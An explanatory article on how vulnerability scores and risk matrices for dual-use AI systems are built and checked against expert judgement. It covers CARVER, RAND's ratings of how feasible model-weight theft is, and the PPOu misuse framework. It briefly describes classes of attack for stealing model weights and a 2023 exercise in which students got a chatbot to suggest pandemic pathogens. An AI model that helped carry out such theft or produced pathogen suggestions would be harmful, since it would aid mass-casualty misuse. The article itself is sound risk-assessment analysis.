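# How vulnerability scores for dual-use AI systems are built and checked against expert judgement

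## What a vulnerability score is and what it means to validate one

A vulnerability score is a number, letter or colour that summarises how easily someone could attack or misuse a system. Military planners score possible targets, security teams score flaws in software, and researchers have recently begun to score the artificial intelligence (AI) tools that biologists use to design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. Most of these are composite scores. An analyst rates several factors, such as how easy the system is to reach and how much harm an attack would do, and a rule combines the ratings into one result. People tend to call the result a vulnerability score even when vulnerability is only one of the factors.

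Validating a score means checking that it measures what its makers say it does. There are several ways to check, and a score can pass one and fail another.

A dual-use AI system is an AI model or tool built for beneficial work that could also help someone cause serious harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, uses a narrower definition from a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. That definition covers only models that are trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Many specialised biology tools are far smaller, and the institute acknowledged in a footnote that small, domain-specific models can also do harm.

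### Why anyone scores these systems

There are more AI tools for biology than the few qualified experts can assess. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, presented a search by the research organisation RAND Europe that found 1,131 of them. A specialist who spent one working day on each would need more than four years, and the list would be out of date long before the end, because most of the 57 tools that the team finally assessed had been released in the 18 months before the research. The assessment was meant to identify which tools deserved a closer look. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated red and another 15 amber.

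Specialists who can judge how a model might help with a biological or chemical weapon are scarce. Their knowledge is often closely guarded, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out, and a company that builds models may have nobody on staff who can assess the danger. An unexamined tool also cannot be assumed safe, since only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in a survey cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had any safeguards.

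How good a score has to be depends on how people use it. If they use it only to choose the next ten tools for expert review, it needs to get the order roughly right near the top. If a score of 4 obliges a developer to restrict access, a 4 also has to correspond to a definite level of vulnerability.

### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and attractiveness

The vocabulary comes mostly from counterterrorism. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviewed more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk and found that the literature centres on threat, vulnerability and consequence. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* defines these terms most clearly, each as something a person could in principle measure. A hypothetical AI protein-design model, which a university group has put online for anyone to download, helps to distinguish the three.

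Threat is the likelihood that someone with the intent and ability to do harm will try. RAND measures it as the probability of a specific kind of attack on a specific target within a specific period. For the protein model, that is the probability that someone who both wants to do harm and has the laboratory training to act on a design will try to use the model for that purpose in the next year.

Vulnerability is how easily someone who tries to cause harm can succeed. RAND measures it as the probability that an attempt leads to damage, regardless of how large the damage is. For the protein model, it depends partly on whether the model's output is useful for causing harm and whether safeguards hinder misuse. It also depends on conditions outside the model, because harm usually requires a chain of steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that existing controls on physical materials may affect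 the real risk more than anything about the model.

Consequence is the harm that follows if the attempt succeeds. Deaths, injuries and economic losses each need their own estimate, and adding them up requires a value judgement about how much money a death is worth.

Attractiveness is how much a tool or target offers an attacker compared with the alternatives, so it can change even when the tool doesn't. If another group releases a better protein model, the university's model becomes less attractive. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) has no entry for attractiveness, but it uses the idea in saying that guards at one building may make the building next door a more attractive target. Analysts often rate attractiveness because they can inspect a tool's price, documentation and abilities, but not the plans of would-be attackers. RAND judged threat to be probably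 the most uncertain of its three components. Attractiveness and threat can differ, though, because a very attractive tool poses little threat if no malicious person has heard of it.

RAND then multiplies:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious attempt to misuse the protein model is 2% per year, that such an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and that a successful one causes 500 casualties on average. The risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × 500, or one expected casualty per year. The three inputs and the result all have real units, so an analyst can compare the result with the same figure for an airport or a power station.

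If the attempt is a hundred times less likely and the result a hundred times worse, the product is 0.0002 × 0.10 × 50,000, which is again one casualty per year. Most people would not regard these as the same problem. RAND acknowledged that an expected value often misrepresents rare and extreme events, but used it anyway, partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of the extremes depend so heavily on assumptions. The multiplication itself is also a problem when an intelligent attacker can respond to the defences. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rejected the product as a tool for calculating terrorism risk but kept the three components as a way to think about it.

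AI evaluators sometimes divide the problem differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. Its evaluation leaves out several abilities, including autonomous biological research, because no standard tests existed for them, although the paper describes them as potentially very important. Any score has this weakness to some degree, because it can't include what nobody can rate.

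### Which arithmetic a rating permits

Hardly anyone can defend a specific percentage such as 2% or 10%, so experts usually give a rating from 1 to 5 instead. DHS calls a method semi-quantitative when its numbers have meaning only within that method, and it defines a risk score as the output of such a method. A score of 12 from one framework therefore has no fixed relation to a score of 12 from another.

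The standard account of how such numbers can be used comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales into four types according to the information their numbers carry. Stevens, a psychologist who studied how loud sounds seem to people, was trying to settle a long dispute over whether sensations could be measured at all.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Example | What it permits |
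|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | 1 for protein design, 2 for vaccine design | Counting cases, finding the commonest category |
| Ordinal | Order | Vulnerability rated from 1 to 5 | The median and percentiles as well |
| Interval | Order and equal distances | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | Differences, means and standard deviations as well |
| Ratio | Equal distances and a true zero | Probability of an attack, number of deaths | Multiplication and statements such as "twice as much" |

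A conclusion should hold under any relabelling that keeps the information in the scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of inches and centimetres, which are equally legitimate, so no finding about length should depend on which one a person used. An ordinal scale records only order, so the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be replaced with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If a result changes when the labels do, the difference is due to the choice of labels rather than the systems being scored.

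A vulnerability index can be calculated to two decimal places even when it is unclear what it measures. The National Research Council described a demonstration in which homeland security analysts asked experts to weigh fences, gates and other protections, then averaged the results into an index for a whole district. With made-up data for downtown Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, which the analysts called "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell whether the 31% referred to expected losses, expected casualties or nothing outside the index. It added that if each figure was uncertain by 20% either way, the "before" index could be 63 and the "after" index 55, which would turn the improvement into a decline.

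### Four ways to combine ratings

Suppose two imaginary tools are each rated from 1 to 5 for threat, vulnerability and consequence. Tool A gets 2, 2 and 5, meaning that few people are likely to try to misuse it, they would probably fail, and success would be a disaster. Tool B gets 3 for all three.

The ranking of the same two tools can depend on how a framework combines their ratings. Adding the ratings gives both tools 9. Multiplying them gives A 20 and B 27, so B looks worse. Taking the maximum gives A 5 and B 3, so A looks worse.

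Scores that add several factors together often weight them. According to RAND, the US government reportedly used weights of nine for population, six for infrastructure and three for threat when it shared out $675 million in city security grants in 2004. In some later grant programmes the weight on threat fell from 0.20 to 0.10, which the National Research Council attributed to a wish to rely less on assumptions about what attackers would do. A weight can therefore be a policy decision, so an analyst cannot always find the "correct" one in the data.

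With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the sums for A and B are no longer tied but 20 and 12. The products, which had put B ahead, are now tied at 64, so multiplying ordinal ratings is no safer than adding them. The maximum still puts A on top, and would under any relabelling applied to all three ratings alike. But using the maximum relies on the hidden assumption that a 5 for threat is as alarming as a 5 for consequence.

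The remaining method is a lookup table, in which designers list the possible combinations and assign a result to each one without doing any arithmetic. The best-known kind is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and consequence categories along the other, where each cell holds a risk level or a colour. Designers can fill in the cells according to their own judgement, for instance by never rating a tool with the highest consequence rating below amber, but every cell needs a justification.

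Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argued against letting a scale's type decide which statistics may be used. They said statisticians had mostly rejected such bans because "forbidden" statistics often give useful answers in practice. They retold a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling the freshmen football shirts with unusually low numbers. Shirt numbers are only names, so a strict reading of the rule forbids averaging them. The statistician in the story averages them anyway, because the complaint is that the numbers are too low and an average helps to check it. Stevens himself had accepted that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and said they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

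The critics seem right that a vulnerability score made by adding ordinal ratings might work well for choosing which tools to review, but they give no reason to believe that any particular sum does. They defend such sums from experience, so developers whose framework breaks the rules should give users some evidence that its score works.

### Four tests that people confuse

The easiest evidence to collect is inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different people agree when they score the same system with the same instructions. If two specialists read the same scoring guide and one gives the protein model a 2 while the other gives it a 5, the score depends on who assigns it. Agreement shows that the instructions are clear enough for different people to apply consistently, but the instructions may still be wrong, since two people with the same training can share a mistake.

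A different comparison tests how closely the framework's scores match the ratings of a panel of experts. This test makes sense if the framework is meant to save the experts' time, but a close match shows that the scores are correct only if the experts are. The National Research Council wanted more evidence of that than the experts' reputation, so it urged the department to write down the assumptions behind experts' probabilities and track how often they proved correct.

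In the strict sense, calibration applies only to probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A rating of 4 out of 5 cannot be well or badly calibrated, because it is not an estimate of how often anything happens. People also use the word loosely. RAND plans a calculator that will give developers a "calibrated self-assessment of risk", which could be calibrated in the strict sense only if the calculator produced probabilities and someone later checked them against events.

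The last test is whether the systems with high scores are the ones that people go on to attack or misuse. This is separate from calibration. If one in a hundred tools is eventually misused, a forecaster who gives every tool a 1% chance of misuse is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which tools will be misused. A framework that produces no probabilities can still rank those tools highest.

The National Research Council used "validation" to mean comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, and "verification" to mean checking that software performs the calculations its developers intended. Federal models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes passed validation because they rest on long records and researchers regularly compare their predictions with what happened. Even so, only about 20 river floods in the United States since 1900 had killed ten or more people, too few for a firm test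 of any model that predicts deaths. There is far less data on serious misuse of AI tools in biology.

Some papers resist the temptation to run one of the easier tests and call the score validated. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for example, describes its risk tiers for biological AI as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not as a validated scoring system.

### Measuring agreement

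Raw percentage agreement overstates how well raters agree when most systems are harmless. Two people who each mark five tools out of a hundred as dangerous, picking them at random, will still agree on about 90 of the hundred. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. Weighted kappa also gives larger disagreements more weight, so scores of 2 and 5 lower it more than scores of 2 and 3. The analyst chooses whether the penalty grows with the gap or with the square of the gap.

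Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. Analysts use it when there are more than two raters or when some raters skipped some systems. They can adapt it to nominal, ordinal, interval or ratio data.

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not their values. It measures how well two orders match, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. The type of scale it requires was once disputed. In 1946 Stevens held that it assumes equal steps between ranks and so needs an interval scale, but by 1959 he had reclassified it as needing only an ordinal scale, according to a table in *Frequently Asked Questions About Level of Measurement*.

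Suppose experts rate four systems 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a framework gives the same systems 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1.00 |
| Systems with identical scores | 0 of 4 |
| Kappa without weights | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, penalty by gap | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, penalty by squared gap | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.73 |

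The weighted figures compare the actual gap between the two sets of scores with the average gap expected if the framework's scores were shuffled at random. The scores differ by 1 on every system, and a random shuffle would leave an average gap of 1.5, which gives 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. With squared gaps, the values are 1 and 3.5, which gives 0.71. Many researchers would report that as substantial agreement. A paper could accurately report any of the figures in the table.

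Suppose experts score four systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a framework scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is 1.00 because both put the systems in the same order, but the framework scores every system one step higher than the experts do. If action starts at 4, the experts would act on one system and the framework would flag two, which doubles the work of a small review team. Scoring too low is worse. If the experts had given 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the framework 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation would still be 1.00, but the framework would miss one of the two systems that the experts wanted to stop.

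An error this regular is simple to fix by subtracting one from every score or moving the trigger from 4 to 5. Finding it requires looking at the scores themselves, because the correlation does not reveal a constant difference. The fix also assumes that the experts' ratings are correct. Eight ratings cannot show whether the framework scores one point too high or the experts score one point too low.

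## CARVER and the scoring of attractiveness to an attacker

CARVER is a method that US special operations forces use to choose targets. The name stands for six criteria: criticality, accessibility, recuperability, vulnerability, effect and recognizability. A planner scores each possible target from 1 to 10 on every criterion, adds the six numbers and puts the targets with the highest totals first. Defenders later adopted the procedure to work out which parts of their own systems an enemy would most want to attack. Vulnerability is only one of the six criteria, so the total measures how attractive a target is to an attacker.

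*Target Analysis Process*, an appendix to a U.S. Army field manual, has a table for each criterion that matches numbers to descriptions. The two ends of each scale, in simplified form, are as follows.

| Criterion | What the planner rates | 9–10 | 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How much output depends on the target | Output stops at once | No significant effect |
| Accessibility | How easily a team can reach it | Easy to reach | Extremely difficult or impossible to reach |
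| Recuperability | Time to repair, replace or bypass it | A month or more | The same day |
| Vulnerability | Whether the team has the means to damage it | Light weapons are enough | Only extreme measures would work |
| Effect | Wider military, political and social results | Overwhelmingly good for the attacker | Overwhelmingly bad for the attacker |
| Recognizability | How easily the team can identify it | Obvious from a distance | Only experts can identify it |

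Each description on the Army's CARVER scales covers two scores. If losing a target would stop output within a day, the planner gives it a 7 or an 8 for criticality, and the Army offers no rule for choosing between them. Two planners who agree on every fact can therefore give the same target totals that differ by six points, one for each criterion.

Adding the scores has odder consequences. The Army calls criticality the primary consideration in targeting, but it has the same weight in the total as recognizability. The Army also acknowledges that effect is closely related to criticality, so an important target tends to get points twice for the same thing. No single score can rule a target out. A target that a team could hardly reach loses at most nine points, and high scores for being important and slow to repair can make up for them. A commander would presumably notice that such a target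 is impractical, since the Army applies the totals only within the limits of the commander's intent.

The Army promises that an officer who has completed the matrix "can comfortably defend his choices", which is a claim about justification, not accuracy. That may be enough for the Army's purposes, because the planner knows what his side wants and what weapons it has. A defender who fills in the same matrix has to guess the attacker's goals and weapons, so the scores become predictions rather than statements of preference.

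### CARVER + Shock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture adapted CARVER to protect the food supply. The FDA's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) adds a seventh criterion, shock, for the combined health, psychological and economic impact on the nation. A team of specialists divides a food supply chain into small parts, such as pieces of equipment, and agrees on a score from 1 to 10 for each part on each criterion. The parts with the highest totals get extra protection first, although an attacker may then switch to another part.

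Before scoring, the team has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. The two agencies assumed that terrorist groups want to kill large numbers of people, and the FDA warned that this assumption strongly affects the scores. A disgruntled employee who only wants to ruin the company might prefer quite different targets.

The FDA kept the Army's names for the criteria but changed what several of them measure. Effect now measures the share of the system's production that an attack would damage. Recuperability still measures recovery time, but a two-month recovery scores 9 or 10 on the Army's scale and 3 or 4 on the FDA's. Because of these differences, totals from the two versions are not comparable.

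The food version of CARVER distinguishes poorly between very large disasters. For criticality, 100 to 1,000 deaths score 5 or 6, 1,000 to 10,000 score 7 or 8, and anything above 10,000 scores 9 or 10. An attack that kills 20,000 people and one that kills two million therefore get the same rating. Shock uses the same thresholds for deaths, so the team counts them twice. Even so, raising the toll from 500 to 5,000 adds only about two points to each criterion, or four in total. A target loses the same four points if it goes from clearly recognisable to difficult to recognise, a trade-off that probably no one would accept if they saw it written out.

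Requiring a consensus also means that later analysts cannot measure inter-rater reliability, because only the agreed score is kept. But the FDA asks teams to record the reason for each score, so outsiders can still challenge the reasoning.

The method is also used outside the food sector. *Targeted assets risk analysis* describes its use in Canada, together with a separate security analysis, to identify which critical infrastructure attackers are likely to target.

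### Attractive to whom?

Oil and chemical companies have a method in which analysts identify the adversaries that a site might face and rate how attractive each asset is to each of them. The same storage tank can be very attractive to a terrorist group and of no interest to a thief. The American Petroleum Institute's *Security Risk Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries* (2026), known as API Standard 780, describes the method and is the current edition of a standard first published in 2013. Moore, in *API Standard 780 Security Risk Assessment Methodology*, traced the standard to a method that the industry developed in 2003.

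Attractiveness is also only one input here, alongside threat, vulnerability and consequence, whereas in CARVER the total score represents attractiveness. The American Petroleum Institute said in earlier guidance that such assessments need not be quantitative, so a company with no basis for numbers can make the comparison in words.

### Two targets with the same total

A hypothetical AI company wants to protect the storage system that holds its best model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the public interface through which customers send the model requests. An analyst scores both with CARVER, and interprets recuperability as the time the company would need to undo the damage from an attack.

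| Criterion | Weights store | Public interface |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | 10 | 5 |
| Accessibility | 2 | 10 |
| Recuperability | 10 | 2 |
| Vulnerability | 3 | 8 |
| Effect | 9 | 5 |
| Recognizability | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **38** | **38** |

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's restrictions or monitoring, and the company cannot take the copy back. But few people can access the stored weights. Anyone can use the interface, where a typical misuse does limited harm and staff can close the account the same day.

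The store scores 29 points on criticality, recuperability and effect, which all concern the damage, and the interface scores only 12. The store therefore needs defences that make a single theft as unlikely as possible, even if they are expensive and slow everyone down. Attempts on the interface will be frequent, so the company needs to detect misuse there quickly and stop it. A manager who sees only the totals might miss this difference, split the security budget evenly and buy the same kind of protection for both.

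Even the tie depends on which number the analyst picked in each two-number band. Other picks could put each total anywhere from 34 to 40, so either target could lead by up to six points with no change to the descriptions.

Rating attractiveness separately for each adversary recovers some of the lost information. On a scale from 1 to 5, the analyst might rate the store 5 for a rival state and 1 for a fraudster who wants help writing scam messages, and rate the interface 2 for the state and 4 for the fraudster. Averaging the ratings produces another tie, at 3 each, but keeping them separate shows the company that the state would prefer the weights and the fraudster would prefer the interface.

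### How feasible is it to steal a model?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) also separates attackers by capability. It identifies 38 classes of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights, and rates how feasible each one is for attackers at five levels. The lowest level is roughly one person with limited professional expertise who can spend several days and $1,000. The highest is roughly a thousand specialists who can spend years and up to $1 billion, a level that only the top-priority operations of the most capable states can reach.

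The ratings run from 1 to 5, but unlike CARVER's numbers they stand for probabilities. A 1 means that a single attempt has up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%. RAND asked experts to assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. An attempt succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remain. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, so the ratings mostly measure vulnerability but also reflect threat to a small degree.

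The lowest band is too wide for a theft that nobody can reverse. An attack with a 10% chance of success and one with a 0.1% chance both score 1, but over ten independent attempts the first has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once and the second has about a 1% chance. RAND pointed out that repeated attempts raise the overall likelihood, but it still counted an attack as feasible only if it scored above 1. It used that rule, along with further consultation with experts, to decide which defences belong at which security level.

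RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It first asked them to estimate the feasibility of attacks, then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts discussed the scores. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND described the published scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than as averages.

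RAND described the experts' agreement in words, without a statistic such as kappa or alpha. The experts differed little on ordinary computer intrusion but widely on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, a category that includes bribery and extortion. They agreed more about weak attackers than about states. Most agreed that the uncertainty about attacks specific to AI was large.

A statistic calculated at the end would have meant little, because people who have seen a draft score no longer rate independently, and an expert who leaves a score unchanged may agree with it or may never have considered it. The initial estimates would have been a better basis for the statistic, at least for attacks that several experts had rated.

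The researchers checked the ratings against some outside evidence and disregarded claims that it directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group whose members had already carried it out several times. This kind of check mostly raises scores, because a known success can show that a 1 is too low, while failed attempts rarely become public and so seldom show that a 5 is too high. RAND still warned that its ratings might be too low, because many of the most sophisticated state operations never become public.

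### The 2026 extension

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's 2024 framework from model weights to the techniques and know-how behind them. It keeps the five attacker levels, carries over 38 classes of attack and adds six. The 2024 framework still applies to weights.

The method of collecting ratings did change. In a May 2025 workshop, twenty experts, half of them attending in person, rated each attack as feasible or not. The team then pooled the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. If all twenty experts consider a 30% chance of success feasible, the attack will presumably score 5, whereas it would score 2 on the 2024 scale. The new score seems to reflect how many experts think an attack could work, rather than how likely they think it is to succeed.

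This makes it hard to interpret the largest apparent difference between the two sets of results. In 2024, all five attacks in the human intelligence category scored 1 for the two weakest levels of attacker. In 2026, the experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at all five levels. Ideas may well be easier than files to get from people, since an employee can give one away in conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also used a different scale and added new items to this category, including risks from former employees, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

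They also compared the experts' ratings of attackers' abilities with their ratings of the defences, and used the resulting "gap scores" to adjust the recommended security levels. This shows whether the recommendations fit the experts' opinions, but the same people supplied both sets of ratings. Their opinions also depended partly on their careers. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered it essential against states. A different mix of experts could have recommended different defences.

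### From theft to misuse

RAND's feasibility ratings cover only the theft of a model, not its later use for harm. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, proposed a way to judge how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose. The framework considers plausibility, performance and observed use, but does not combine them into a composite score.

Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful task even once. Testers usually check this by posing as a malicious user. If they fail, they can't tell whether the system lacks the ability or they asked in the wrong way. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledged that no standard threshold exists for "plausible enough". They suggested a safety margin, so that a system that nearly manages the task still counts if further training could close the gap.

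Performance comes closest to attractiveness. It is how well the system does the task, including its cost and reliability, and whether it beats the alternatives. A model that only repeats what a simple search would find offers an attacker little, even if its answers look alarming. Goldstein and Sastry discussed a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise had not tested whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear-cut results.

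Observed use means who actually misuses the system, for what purpose and how often. Expectations about it can be badly wrong. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide from the police. More precise ratings of the Soviet threat would not have helped the analysts, because they had the wrong attacker and the wrong purpose.

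Evidence of actual misuse is biased because investigators see only detected cases. If the most skilled users are also the best at hiding, the record will make misuse look clumsier than it is. The framework puts questions in a sensible order, but Goldstein and Sastry reported no test of whether people who follow it make better predictions.

### Little validation

There is very little evidence that attractiveness ratings predict what attackers choose. No published study appears to have compared CARVER totals with the targets people later attacked, and the Army and FDA documents describe the procedure without reporting any test of it. The attractiveness ratings in API Standard 780 also seem to have no public test. The FDA's *Vulnerability Assessments* describes a review that found that processing steps could be grouped by type of activity. This grouping may make the results easier to apply to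 other factories, but it is a pattern in the assessments and doesn't show whether they predict attacks.

Serious attacks are too rare to show soon whether the scores predict attackers' choices, but some easier tests are possible. Two teams could score the same factory separately and compare the results, which would at least measure reliability. Organisers could also ask people playing the attacker to choose targets without seeing the scores, then check whether they pick those with high totals. However, these choices would reflect the players' own ideas about what a terrorist wants.

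A company that runs a public AI interface can gather real evidence by recording which misuses its staff expect, then comparing the list with what its monitoring detects. If someone steals the weights and runs the model on their own machines, the company cannot monitor how it is used.

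## The five-by-five risk matrix and rare catastrophes

CARVER gives a total score, whereas a risk matrix gives a colour for each pairing of likelihood and consequence. Organisations use these matrices in areas such as terrorism, highway construction and climate change, but in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. The errors Cox identified in them matter a great deal for very unlikely events with very large consequences, such as a deliberately started pandemic.

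### How a matrix is built

Designers first choose a grid size, most often five by five. They then divide each axis into categories, preferably with numerical limits, and colour every cell. Green usually marks an acceptable risk, yellow a risk to monitor and reduce if possible, and red a risk that must be reduced. Many organisations also number the categories and multiply each cell's two numbers to rank risks within each colour.

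*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) gives an oil-industry example of a matrix with six categories on each axis. Engineers who are losing fluid while drilling a well consider three possible outcomes. The worst is a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas.

| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Likelihood score | Cost score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 | 4 | 20 |
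| Trouble controlling the well | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The matrix colours severe fluid losses red and the other two outcomes yellow, so the engineers would deal with the blowout last. Thomas and colleagues later assumed costs of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, which give expected losses of $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million. The blowout then ranks first, with an expected loss about twice that of either other outcome. Even $50 million is low for a blowout. BP's losses from the Macondo disaster were on the scale of $50 billion, and a blowout of that size would have received the same score of 6.

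### Three conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox asked what a matrix must look like for its colours to agree with the usual formula, risk = probability × consequence. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through his argument. Both axes run from 0 to 1, where a consequence of 1 is the worst outcome considered, and the categories on each axis are equally wide.

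Weak consistency, the minimum requirement for a risk matrix, means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose two neighbouring cells both cover likelihoods from 0.6 to 0.8, with the green cell covering consequences from 0.4 to 0.6 and the red cell covering 0.6 to 0.8. A risk in the green cell with a likelihood of 0.79 and a consequence of 0.59 multiplies to 0.47, which is larger than the 0.37 for a risk in the red cell with 0.61 for both. The same problem arises wherever red and green cells share an edge, so a consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

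Weak consistency also means that no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. These cells include likelihoods or consequences arbitrarily close to zero, so they always contain some risks that are smaller than some green ones.

Betweenness means that a small rise in both likelihood and consequence should not take a risk straight from green to red. The risk has to pass through a cell of an intermediate colour first.

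Consistent colouring means that risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can achieve this exactly, because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight. Cox therefore required it only for red and green. A cell whose risks overlap with those of both red and green cells becomes yellow.

Together the conditions leave designers almost no freedom. The whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the second column and second row can't contain any red. With three colours, only one colouring of a 3×3 grid satisfies all the conditions, and only one of a 4×4 grid. A 5×5 grid has two. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces one of them:

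| Likelihood | Consequence 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Seventeen of the 25 cells are green. Yellow overlaps with both red and green, so only a comparison between a red hazard and a green one is certain to be right. If hazards are spread evenly over this grid, about one pair in six consists of a red and a green. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can compare less than 10% of pairs correctly and unambiguously.

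On a grid like this, Cox's conditions require the bottom row to be green even for the worst possible consequence, because the row includes events with practically no chance of happening. A designer who wants every cell with the highest consequence rating to be at least amber therefore has to break those conditions. That may be reasonable, since many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. The US military standard MIL-STD-882C makes a similar choice by rating an improbable catastrophe as medium. It also rates a frequent event with negligible effects as medium, which is harder to defend.

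### When a coin toss does better

The conditions limit the errors but don't eliminate them. The errors get worse when likelihood and consequence are negatively correlated, meaning that the worst events are also the rarest. Cox showed that a matrix can then rank risks less accurately than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, a 2×2 grid in which frequency falls by exactly as much as severity rises.

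Suppose a hazard's frequency and severity always add up to 0.75 and each axis divides at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has one high rating and one low one, so the matrix rates it medium. Its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 has two low ratings, so the matrix rates it low, although its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one. If frequencies are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 and a coin toss settles ties, the matrix puts 28% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for tossing a coin for every pair.

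Real hazards rarely fall on such a tidy line, but negative correlation is common. Vatanpour and colleagues pointed out that people work hardest to prevent the most serious events, which makes those events rarer. Misuse of AI probably has the same pattern, with many petty frauds and very few attempts at mass murder. (Threat and vulnerability can be correlated too, but a matrix with a single likelihood axis hides this.)

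Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood, using frequencies from 1987 to 1996. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the conditions for failure were present. Yet in the real data, no infection landed in a higher-risk colour than one with a greater calculated risk. Epstein–Barr virus, in yellow, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than anything in green. To find an error, the researchers had to add four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these landed in yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus stayed green with a risk of 10 on the same curve.

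This is somewhat reassuring, but twelve infections is a small sample, and none fell in the two highest risk categories. The "true" risks also depended on judgement, because the researchers assigned each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000. With those severities, the risk came out at 0.1 for HIV and 3 for TT virus, which they had placed in the lowest severity category. Making HIV's severity a hundred times larger would have reversed the order.

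### Range compression and movable boundaries

Green in the blood-infection matrix covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Cox's term for giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes is range compression. It happens at the top of the frequency scale as well as the severity scale. Krisper retold an example in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent" under MIL-STD-882C, so their ratings depend only on the size of each spill, and the larger spill is rated higher. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

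Thomas and colleagues measured the distortion by dividing the percentage increase in the underlying quantity by the percentage increase in its score. In the drilling matrix, moving from the third cost category to the fourth raises the typical cost by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, but raises the score by only 33%, which gives a ratio of 11.4. The ratio averaged 5,935 for the probability scale in one published oil-industry matrix.

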